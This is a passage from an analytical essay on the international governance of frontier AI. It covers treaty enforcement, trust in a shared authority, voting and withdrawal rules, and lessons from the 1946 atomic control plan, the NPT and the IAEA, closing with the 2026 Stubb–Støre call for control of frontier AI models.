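Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with uncertified states would lose its own certificate and face the same trade bans. In the example, it would save 0.2 and lose more than 5. Each member would also write the bans into its domestic law, so governments would have to cooperate to stop enforcing them. This is a clever answer for small and medium-sized members but less convincing for the largest, because the other members would lose access to most frontier AI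 if they decertified the United States.

Punishing outsiders with Nordhaus's tariff may leave members better off, because the tariff brings in revenue and a large economy that imposes a moderate one can also push down the price it pays for imports. This assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted trade law to forbid retaliation. Chip controls do not offer members these gains. Their best protection against free-riding is that only a few suppliers have to take part, which makes it easier to notice when one does not.

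### Could pressure create a rival bloc?

Excluded states may respond by trading with one another and building what members refuse to sell them. If a state loses 6 from exclusion but a rival bloc can make up a third of that, its net loss is only 4, which is no longer enough reason to join. Each country that enters the rival bloc also makes it more useful to the next. Penalties that would otherwise draw states into a single club could then split them between two, each afraid that the other is ahead.

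The danger depends mainly on who is outside. If the United States and China both belonged, the remaining states would struggle to form a bloc, because they would lack most of the chips and experienced developers. Finke considers a similar case, in which China and the NATO countries have signed and only weaker states remain outside. But China has the beginnings of a chip industry, a large market and strong models to offer partners, so if it stayed out, pressure on other countries might push some of them towards Beijing. A coalition without China would probably gain more by negotiating with it than by trying to isolate it.

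Members can also make a rival bloc less attractive by giving outsiders a say. Trager and colleagues want states without frontier developers to have seats on the organisation's board, and safeguards against governments that try to use the organisation for unrelated political ends. They accept that a small group may have to start. But if that group had already settled the standards, later members would be joining under rules they had no part in making.

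Pressure is less likely to harden a country's opposition if the country knows how to get the pressure lifted. South Korea could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining, and Mexico could recover its aviation rating by improving its regulator. The United States has offered China no comparable way to end American chip controls.

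## Why would a state trust the authority it helped to create?

The powers that let an authority deal with cheats and outsiders would also let it harm its own members. Its inspectors could find any member's secret data centre, and its council could stop any member's training run. Keohane (1995), in *Hobbes's Dilemma and Institutional Change in World Politics*, described the general problem. Self-interested people who fear one another have no security unless someone holds concentrated power. But rulers are self-interested too, and those with unlimited power will probably prey on the people they protect.

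### Strong enough to protect, strong enough to harm

Hobbes accepted this risk and still wanted an undivided sovereign. Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government*, thought this a foolish bargain because it puts everyone under the law except one man, who keeps all the liberty of the state of nature and gains the power to abuse it without punishment. People who agree to this protect themselves from polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke wanted an assembly to make the laws and its members to obey them like everyone else. An AI authority that exempted its own laboratory from the limits it set for others would violate this principle.

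A century later, Kant expressed a similar fear about states in *Perpetual Peace*. He distinguished the peace of despotism, which lies "on the graveyard of freedom", from a peace that rests on a balance between vigorous competitors. He also thought laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would end in anarchy. Yet he believed reason requires states to accept common laws, as individuals do. Since states reject this in practice, he settled for a league that prevents war without ruling its members, and he admitted that war could always break out again.

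In a later lecture, *Hobbes's Dilemma and the Liberal Quest for World Order*, Keohane (2014) argued that the second half of the dilemma, the danger of a despot, vanishes at the global level, because a world state has never existed and is not in prospect. But the same lecture describes a global body that harmed people who had no protection against it. To cut off money for terrorists, the UN Security Council set up a committee that met in secret and decided whose bank accounts governments must freeze. The committee relied on American and British intelligence, gave no warning and allowed no appeal. Governments could ask it to remove a name, but removal required a unanimous vote.

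Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's sanctions list, sued in the European courts and won in 2008. The European Court of Justice had no power over the Council, but it refused to let Europe freeze his assets without a fair procedure. Under this pressure, the Council appointed a Canadian judge as ombudsperson to hear complaints. According to Keohane, her decision to remove a name stood unless the sanctions committee voted unanimously to reverse it, and 26 people had come off the list by the end of 2013. Although the Council never became a despot, for years it let its strongest members decide who was dangerous. An AI authority that depended on American intelligence to find secret data centres could develop the same problem.

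Limits on a ruler's power can also make the ruler stronger. Absolute rulers such as the Habsburg emperors repeatedly defaulted on their debts, and lenders had little reason to trust a king whom no law could force to repay. Keohane explains that constitutional governments could borrow at lower interest because their promises were believable. An AI authority would need access and secret information more than loans, but for similar reasons, governments will show more to inspectors who cannot misuse what they see.

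### What the most capable AI would add

Even an absolute ruler depends on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse to obey. If AI systems did much of this work, whoever controlled the systems would need less cooperation from others. Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people in command of a national superintelligence project might overthrow their own democracy. An international project would shift that danger above the national level, where citizens have no elections or courts of their own to resist with.

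The danger is greatest in an operating body that alone may build frontier AI. Its members would have given up the means to build a rival system, and might be unable to judge whether its advice was honest or its systems were safe. Finke warns that a joint project of this kind, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single member. States would therefore be unusually reluctant to create it. They would also have to worry about who might capture it. The country that hosted its computers could seize them, and a member that supplied most of its staff might steer its decisions.

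A verifying body is much less frightening because it would have no frontier system of its own and so could not overpower a government. Its inspectors might still leak secrets or favour one side. States can reduce the danger further by limiting what the body may do and keeping some powers for themselves, but each of these safeguards makes the authority less effective in some way.

### What the safeguards cost

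The simplest safeguard is a limited mandate, with the treaty listing what the authority may do. It could let inspectors measure large training runs, for example, but give them no say over what chatbots may discuss. But a narrow mandate goes out of date as the technology changes. If methods improve until a dangerous system needs a tenth of the computing power, an authority that may inspect only the largest sites will miss it. So somebody must be able to widen the mandate, and members will want a veto over that. The European Community worked this way when Keohane described it in 1995. Its law overrode national law, but every member could veto changes to the founding treaty.

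Voting rules determine how easily the authority can act within its mandate. Suppose ten members vote independently on whether to halt a training run. Each has a 90 per cent chance of voting to halt a dangerous run and, through error or rivalry, a 30 per cent chance of voting to halt a harmless one.

| Votes needed to halt a run | Chance of halting a dangerous run | Chance of halting a harmless run |
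|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten | 99% | 1% |
| Seven of ten, including both veto holders | 81% | 0.5% |
| All ten | 35% | Almost none |

Requiring unanimity protects members almost entirely from unjustified orders, but it also blocks about two in three justified ones. Locke thought that a community that needed everyone's consent to act would dissolve almost as soon as it formed, since some people are always absent and interests always conflict. He expected majorities to decide unless the founders had expressly agreed on a larger number.

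The two vetoes appear to do little harm in the table only because it assumes that members vote independently. If the dangerous run were American and the United States held a veto, the chance of halting it would be close to zero. Yet neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to join a body that could outvote it on something so important. Washington and Moscow had already disagreed over the veto in 1946, when they discussed international control of atomic energy.

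Negotiators can limit the power of a veto by changing what happens when members fail to agree. Before the reform that followed Kadi's case, a deadlock kept a person's name on the sanctions list. Afterwards, a deadlock removed it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran instead made punishment the default. Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not block the return of sanctions. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a state's access to chips after a serious complaint until members voted to restore it. However, a rival could then trigger the penalty with a false complaint.

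Members could also divide control of the authority's equipment. An operating body could spread its chips over several countries and require several governments to approve each large training run. No host could then take over the project alone, and the staff could not run it in secret. But thieves and spies would have more sites to attack, and the need for several approvals would slow the authority's response to an emergency.

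National reserve powers let a government refuse to carry out a decision on its own territory, as the European court did in the Kadi case. A single refusal can do serious damage because it may give everyone a way to avoid the decision. Keohane notes that the whole sanctions system was at risk, since people on the list could have escaped it by moving to Europe. If one member of an AI authority could refuse to enforce a training limit, developers would have a reason to move there. Reserve powers do less damage when they cover how a state carries out a decision, such as the security clearance of inspectors, but not the limit itself.

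### Can the strongest state promise to hold back?

Members will also fear whichever state is ahead, however well the authority behaves. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use advanced AI to destroy their sovereignty, so that a frightened rival would be less likely to attack first. Patell and Guest discuss promises by one state, but an authority that held the strongest AI would have to make much the same promise to its members.

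Such a promise is hard to believe because the state making it may later become so powerful that today's penalties no longer matter to it. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or because current leaders find that they can dominate other states.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to work out which promises could be credible. State A expects to gain decisive power and is either restrained or aggressive, but only A knows which. State B can wait or start a preventive war, which harms both sides. If B waits, an aggressive A can gain V by dominating B, while a restrained A gains nothing from it. Let m be what A loses by breaking a promise not to dominate B. An aggressive A gets V − m if it breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If it would gain 100 from domination and lose 30 from a ruined reputation,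 it breaks the promise.

Suppose that A pays m at the start as a gesture of goodwill. It gets V − m if it later tramples B and −m if it does not, so the payment gives it no reason to hold back. The payment does not reveal A's intentions either, because an aggressive A would also make it. An aggressive A has the most to gain from avoiding a preventive war and surviving until it is dominant. To reassure B, A therefore needs to face a loss that it suffers only if it breaks its word.

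The United States could begin with fairly ordinary measures. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, which would make it harder for a president to break the promise quietly. Patell and Guest think that each measure is weak alone but that several together might reassure a rival.

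Their more speculative ideas would have the United States put valuable assets at risk or limit its own ability to strike first. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or arrange for key military systems to shut down automatically on credible evidence of an American first strike.

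Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were sure that the United States would become dominant and would want to trample them. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse certain requests, and a rival would struggle to confirm that no secret system existed. Even a system that refused to attack anyone might invent technology for a weapon or help build a successor without the same restraint. A dominant United States might also take its chips back by force. Some gestures could alarm rivals. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might lead them to think that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest also think Washington is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today.

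Real rivals are much less certain than this worst case assumes, because they do not know whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States will get that power first, or how it would use it. A modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack, and it would need to last only until the others caught up. Patell and Guest leave open whether several states acting together could give stronger guarantees. Placing chips abroad looks like the best candidate, because members could hold one another's chips, so each would have something to lose.

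### How would the limits end?

A government may accept a limit on AI more readily if it knows when the limit will be lifted. But Finke found no criteria for ending the treaty as a whole in a survey of major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. These agreements mainly regulate how a single state can leave. The treaty banning biological weapons, for example, has no end date, but a member can withdraw with three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events.

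Negotiators would struggle to write such criteria for AI, because experts do not agree on what would make further development safe. Finke examines several candidates:

- A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.
- A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its judgement about which risks matter most.
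- A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that stronger systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

Finke recommends postponing the question while the limits are already in force. The proposal follows the example of the 1985 ozone agreement, which committed states mainly to research and led to binding rules in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Under the AI agreement, members would limit training at once and set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. Members would have five years to agree on them. If they failed, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

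This arrangement gives the organisation influence without the final say, because it cannot impose conditions that are too strict or too lax. But if an extension also needs everyone's agreement, a member that wants the limits to disappear can simply reject every proposal until the five years are over. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough, at least for moving to the next phase. The other members would then have to trust that group.

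During the five years, a member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long, so a member that gave notice when an outsider began building one would be free of the limits at about the time the outsider could start training. If the notice period were a year, the member might remain bound by them for another eight months while the outsider moved ahead. If construction became faster, even four months could be too long.

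Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010 require at least four months' notice of withdrawal, which puts four months at the 28th percentile. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Such clauses have caused bitter disputes, for example when North Korea used one to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless all the parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw.

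### Does an easy exit make the authority hollow?

A right to leave limits what a state risks by joining. If the authority turns out to be biased, or the danger smaller than it seemed, the state can withdraw. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because governments may change their minds about it within a year. Finke argues that states with no acceptable way out are more likely to break the rules, and open departure is better for the other members than secret cheating because it gives them a warning.

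The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender its chips, and it still faces the threat of attack. These rules would protect the remaining members better. But a government that already distrusts the authority might never join, because it could not leave with its AI industry intact.

How much an easy exit weakens the agreement depends on why a state would leave. A state that gives four months' notice will probably not race alone, because its rival can prepare to restart at the same time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it would give up the 50 from mutual restraint and get 12 from a mutual race. So two well-matched powers would gain nothing by leaving to get ahead, provided both obeyed the limits until the notice expired and could restart equally fast.

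A state becomes tempted to leave when it no longer sees the game in this way. A new president may think the danger is exaggerated, or a government that has built many more data centres during the pause may expect to win a race. Having to give four months' notice would not stop either of them. A powerful member could also threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession. Because any member might leave soon, each would keep researchers and computers ready to restart, which would also make a secret breakout faster.

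A convening body loses little if members can leave at any time, and a verifying body can work with a short notice period if inspections continue until the last day. Withdrawal is a bigger problem for an enforcing body, because a state ordered to stop could leave instead of obeying. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that withdraws during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by holding a departing state to its obligations until inspectors finish any open investigation. The investigation would need a deadline so that rivals couldn't prolong it.

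Leaving an operating body would be hardest of all, since a member could take copies of shared models with it or find that it had no frontier industry to go back to. Keohane observed in 1995 that members could probably leave the European Community without facing force, but might in effect be unable to recover the authority they had transferred to it. Britain left the Community's successor, the European Union, in 2020, more than three years after voting to do so, and it still had its own parliament, courts and civil service to take the powers back. But a state that had closed its AI laboratories would have to rebuild them, perhaps while the authority it no longer trusted kept the most capable systems in the world.

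## What happened when states tried to put nuclear technology under common control?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs. States would have depended on it much as they would on an operating body for AI. The negotiations failed within a year. States later accepted weaker controls, which most of them still follow.

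### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In December 1945 Joseph Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the control of atomic energy. The United States needed a proposal to take to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to write one. The group's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March.

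The experts considered letting states run their own nuclear plants while inspectors checked that nobody made bombs. But a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, and they concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against a state that diverted it. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should have a monopoly on four activities:

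- finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, which the experts called a "red light", whereas if states may mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what each mine's owner intends. The authority would also do its own research, because a mere police force would soon know too little to notice new dangers. In June, The Spectator (1946) agreed that inspectors "would not always know what to look for", but pointed out that every state would have to surrender sovereign rights to such an authority.

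States and companies could still do work that the experts considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the experts thought nobody could turn into bombs without a large technical effort. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that such fuel is not technically possible, so the experts' division between safe and dangerous work was partly mistaken.

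To reassure members, the authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the authority collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages. The experts admitted that this would end the American monopoly sooner (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), but they expected the monopoly to disappear anyway.

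### What Baruch changed and what Moscow offered

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan. Baruch rewrote it before presenting it, keeping the international authority but leaving most mining and refining to private companies. His other changes caused more trouble with Moscow.

Baruch wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause made little difference, because if a great power broke the agreement, other states could go to war whatever the Council decided.

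Baruch also wanted the Soviet Union to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey, having given up very little.

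A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each state would punish offenders under its own laws, and a committee would oversee compliance under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. Each government wanted the other to perform first, and Hobbes thought it unreasonable to perform first without a power that could make both sides keep their word.

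In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, so the abstentions were enough to stop it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

### Why did the plan fail?

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for common control to fail. One was the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between reassuring a rival and exposing oneself to it. Washington wanted enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb project, but with that access it could also have learned where to attack. Moscow had reason to worry, since several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had the bomb. The United States also had a weakness to hide, because it still had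 fewer than 20 bombs in 1947.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement very much. American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe against larger Soviet forces, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by late 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

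*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. Stalin's dislike of inspectors fits that conclusion, but the paper leaves out how unequal the terms were. A Soviet adviser expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American", and the United States and its allies did dominate the UN at the time.

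Better diplomacy might have removed some obstacles. Baruch changed the experts' plan partly because he refused to be its "messenger boy", and quarrels over eastern Europe and Iran were making both governments more suspicious. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think success required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. In terms of the earlier games, Stalin seems to have preferred building a bomb whatever Washington did, so assurance alone could not have changed his mind.

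This is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore draw their lessons more from how people behaved during the attempt than from its outcome. They found that radical plans can become official policy when a new technology frightens people, and that hard-headed politicians may support them. But the support can be shallow. Baruch's team favoured international control only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and dropped it when Moscow refused those terms. When a government or an AI company endorses an international authority, the terms it would accept are better evidence of its commitment than the endorsement.

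### The bargain states did accept

In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. States kept their mines, reactors and any bombs they had. The agency would help them use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they did not use that help to make weapons. It now has about 180 members.

By the 1960s both superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the following decade, and Moscow was especially afraid of a West German bomb. The two governments drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to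 acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and faced fewer new rivals. The other members accepted worse terms, but they gained a reason to believe that their neighbours would hold back too, which they could not get alone. This mattered to Argentina and Brazil, because each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes, and both countries later joined the treaty. The United States had also promised to protect many richer countries, such as West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for a bomb. The five powers' promise to disarm was the weakest part of the bargain because it had no deadline.

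IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, work rather like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency aims to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, the amount it treats as enough for a first bomb. If the plutonium is in a form a state could use in a bomb within weeks, the agency aims to notice the loss within about a month.

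An audit of declared material can miss a secret programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working on a bomb, partly at a site that the IAEA visited regularly. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. About 140 states have brought it into force. The IAEA still cannot punish states, and its 35-member board can only report them to the Security Council.

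The experts of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspection, which has worked for members that mainly wanted to reassure one another. But they were not entirely wrong, since Iraq showed that a determined government could evade inspection, at least under the original rules.

Exporters added another barrier after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Seven supplier states, including both superpowers, began to agree on common rules for nuclear sales, and their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments. Members have agreed to sell reactors, fuel and related equipment to states without recognised nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities. These rules are not a treaty, and each government enforces them through its own export laws. A supplier gains from them because it can refuse a dangerous sale without losing the business to a less careful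 competitor.

### Four states outside the treaty

The NPT had 191 parties at its 2026 review conference, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). That number still includes North Korea, because the other members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that never joined. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons.

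India objected that the treaty divided the world permanently into nuclear haves and have-nots. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, which placed it among the haves. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. It tested weapons openly in 1998, and the sanctions that followed were mild and brief. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers' group to exempt India from its main rule in return for inspections at civilian sites. India got one of the treaty's chief benefits without joining because it had a large market and the United States wanted it as a partner.

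Pakistan followed India in developing nuclear weapons. It had lost a war to India in 1971, and the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan brought home designs for enriching uranium from his work in the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan continued its programme and tested weapons in 1998, a few weeks after India did. Khan's network also sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

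Israel built a reactor with French help and probably had a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It has never confirmed having one. American records suggest that in 1969 President Richard Nixon agreed to stop pressing Israel to join the treaty as long as it did not test or declare a weapon. The secrecy makes it easier for Arab members to stay in the treaty, but they continue to raise the issue. The 2015 review conference failed because members disagreed over a proposal for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

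North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium did not match its declaration. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, then froze its programme in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors. After that deal collapsed, it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of its original notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. Severe sanctions have not reversed its decision to leave.

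### Why the treaty survived them

Each new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, but most members of the treaty keep most of its benefit, so nuclear proliferation is not a strict weakest-link problem. India's bomb endangered Pakistan and worried China, but restraint still had value for Mexico and Sweden, which had little to fear from it.

The outsiders could not overturn the international order either. A small arsenal can deter an attack, but India could not use one to disarm the United States or rule its neighbours. Members therefore had decades to respond, and they sanctioned some outsiders and quietly accepted others. The treaty even stayed in force for 22 years without two of the five states it allowed to keep nuclear weapons, since France and China joined only in 1992.

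Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or staying outside it has also been unattractive for most states. A bomb programme is expensive and can frighten a neighbour into starting its own. A state that tries to build a bomb may lose its nuclear suppliers and its allies' protection, and few governments want to be as isolated as North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as its security improved, and joined the treaty in 1991.

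Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) counts only nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, because many members would never have built a bomb anyway. The nine states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, so the treaty has been much better at limiting the number of nuclear states than at disarming them.

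### Under strain in 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every few years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the line and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

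*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because such disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. But Iran was not the only difficulty in 2026. The five recognised nuclear states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

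The members' obligations do not depend on a conference document, so the treaty remains in force until at least the next review in 2031 and probably long after. Iran's possible departure is a more serious threat. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. In late November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the country's leaders decided to leave, Vesti.bg (2026) reported.

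According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, Ebrahim Rezaei, the committee's spokesman, complained that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from nuclear powers. Iran's breach of its obligations weakens the complaint, but other governments may still notice that its inspected sites came under attack. An AI authority would face a similar problem if states thought that declaring a data centre would help someone bomb it.

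### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because it is a rare one in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding a race and people inside the leading state considered giving up its monopoly. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House rejected the nuclear model for AI in a 2023 essay, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The history is probably more useful for judging which bargains states will accept than for designing inspections, because AI and nuclear technology differ in ways that affect inspection.

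Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, since inspectors could count them. But an inventory would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, as it can with plutonium, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. States can also misjudge how long scarcity will hold back a rival. The United States secretly tried to monopolise high-grade uranium, and officials thought the Soviet Union lacked enough of it to build a bomb soon, but the Soviets tested one within four years. Estimates of how long China will depend on foreign chips could be just as wrong.

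Nuclear energy supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and most countries can do without it, so most members gave up little by accepting the NPT's limits. AI is already used across the economy, and the same model may help with both medical research and a cyberattack. The 1946 plan depended on a fuel that was safe for civilians to hold. AI has no proven equivalent, since users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. An AI authority could still offer access to civilian technology in exchange for inspections, but keeping that technology out of military use would be harder.

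Private ownership of AI is a smaller obstacle to international control than it seems. Companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, but the IAEA also inspects privately owned power plants because the member state answers for them. Governments' lack of expertise may be a harder problem. In 1946 the US government could consult scientists from its own bomb project, but governments today would need AI companies to explain the work that governments wanted to restrict.

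The best reason to hope for a shared AI authority is that only two states build frontier AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised five nuclear-weapon states, and an agreement between the superpowers made it possible. An AI treaty could copy the NPT's unequal terms by letting the United States and China continue under limits while everyone else held back. However, most of the other states could become rich without the weapons they gave up, and they would be much less willing to give up the right to build AI.

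Nuclear rules also had time to mature. The NPT took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and inspectors can use the same figure of 8 kilograms for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. AI limits would go out of date much faster, so an agreement that revised them only at review conferences every five years would soon be limiting the wrong things. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years.

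The value of nuclear weapons also levels off, because once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. This plateau made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. If there is none, the leading states will find it harder to agree on a level at which to stop.

People in 1946 had photographs of two destroyed cities, while much of the danger from advanced AI is still known only from theory and laboratory tests, which makes agreement about it harder to reach. But even seeing what nuclear weapons could do was not enough to make either the Soviet or the American government give them up. Stalin seems not to have feared an arms race, and most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead.

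## Can an authority begin without the leading states and companies?

The nuclear treaty began with a bargain between the two superpowers, who then brought in most other states. With AI, countries without a frontier developer have moved first. Between September and November 2026 they joined appeals from New York, Paris and Bridgetown, while the United States and China dealt mainly with each other.

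### Three appeals in nine weeks

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations on 21 September. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks.
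- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The original list has 22 signatories. Two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports count 21, including *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India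 as the notable absentees. Leaders of other countries could add their names later.

Signing committed these leaders to little. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution, and as Hindustan Times pointed out, the statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The institution they have in mind would be a convening body that also does some verification. How much is unclear, because "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or merely publishing methods for national testers to use. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

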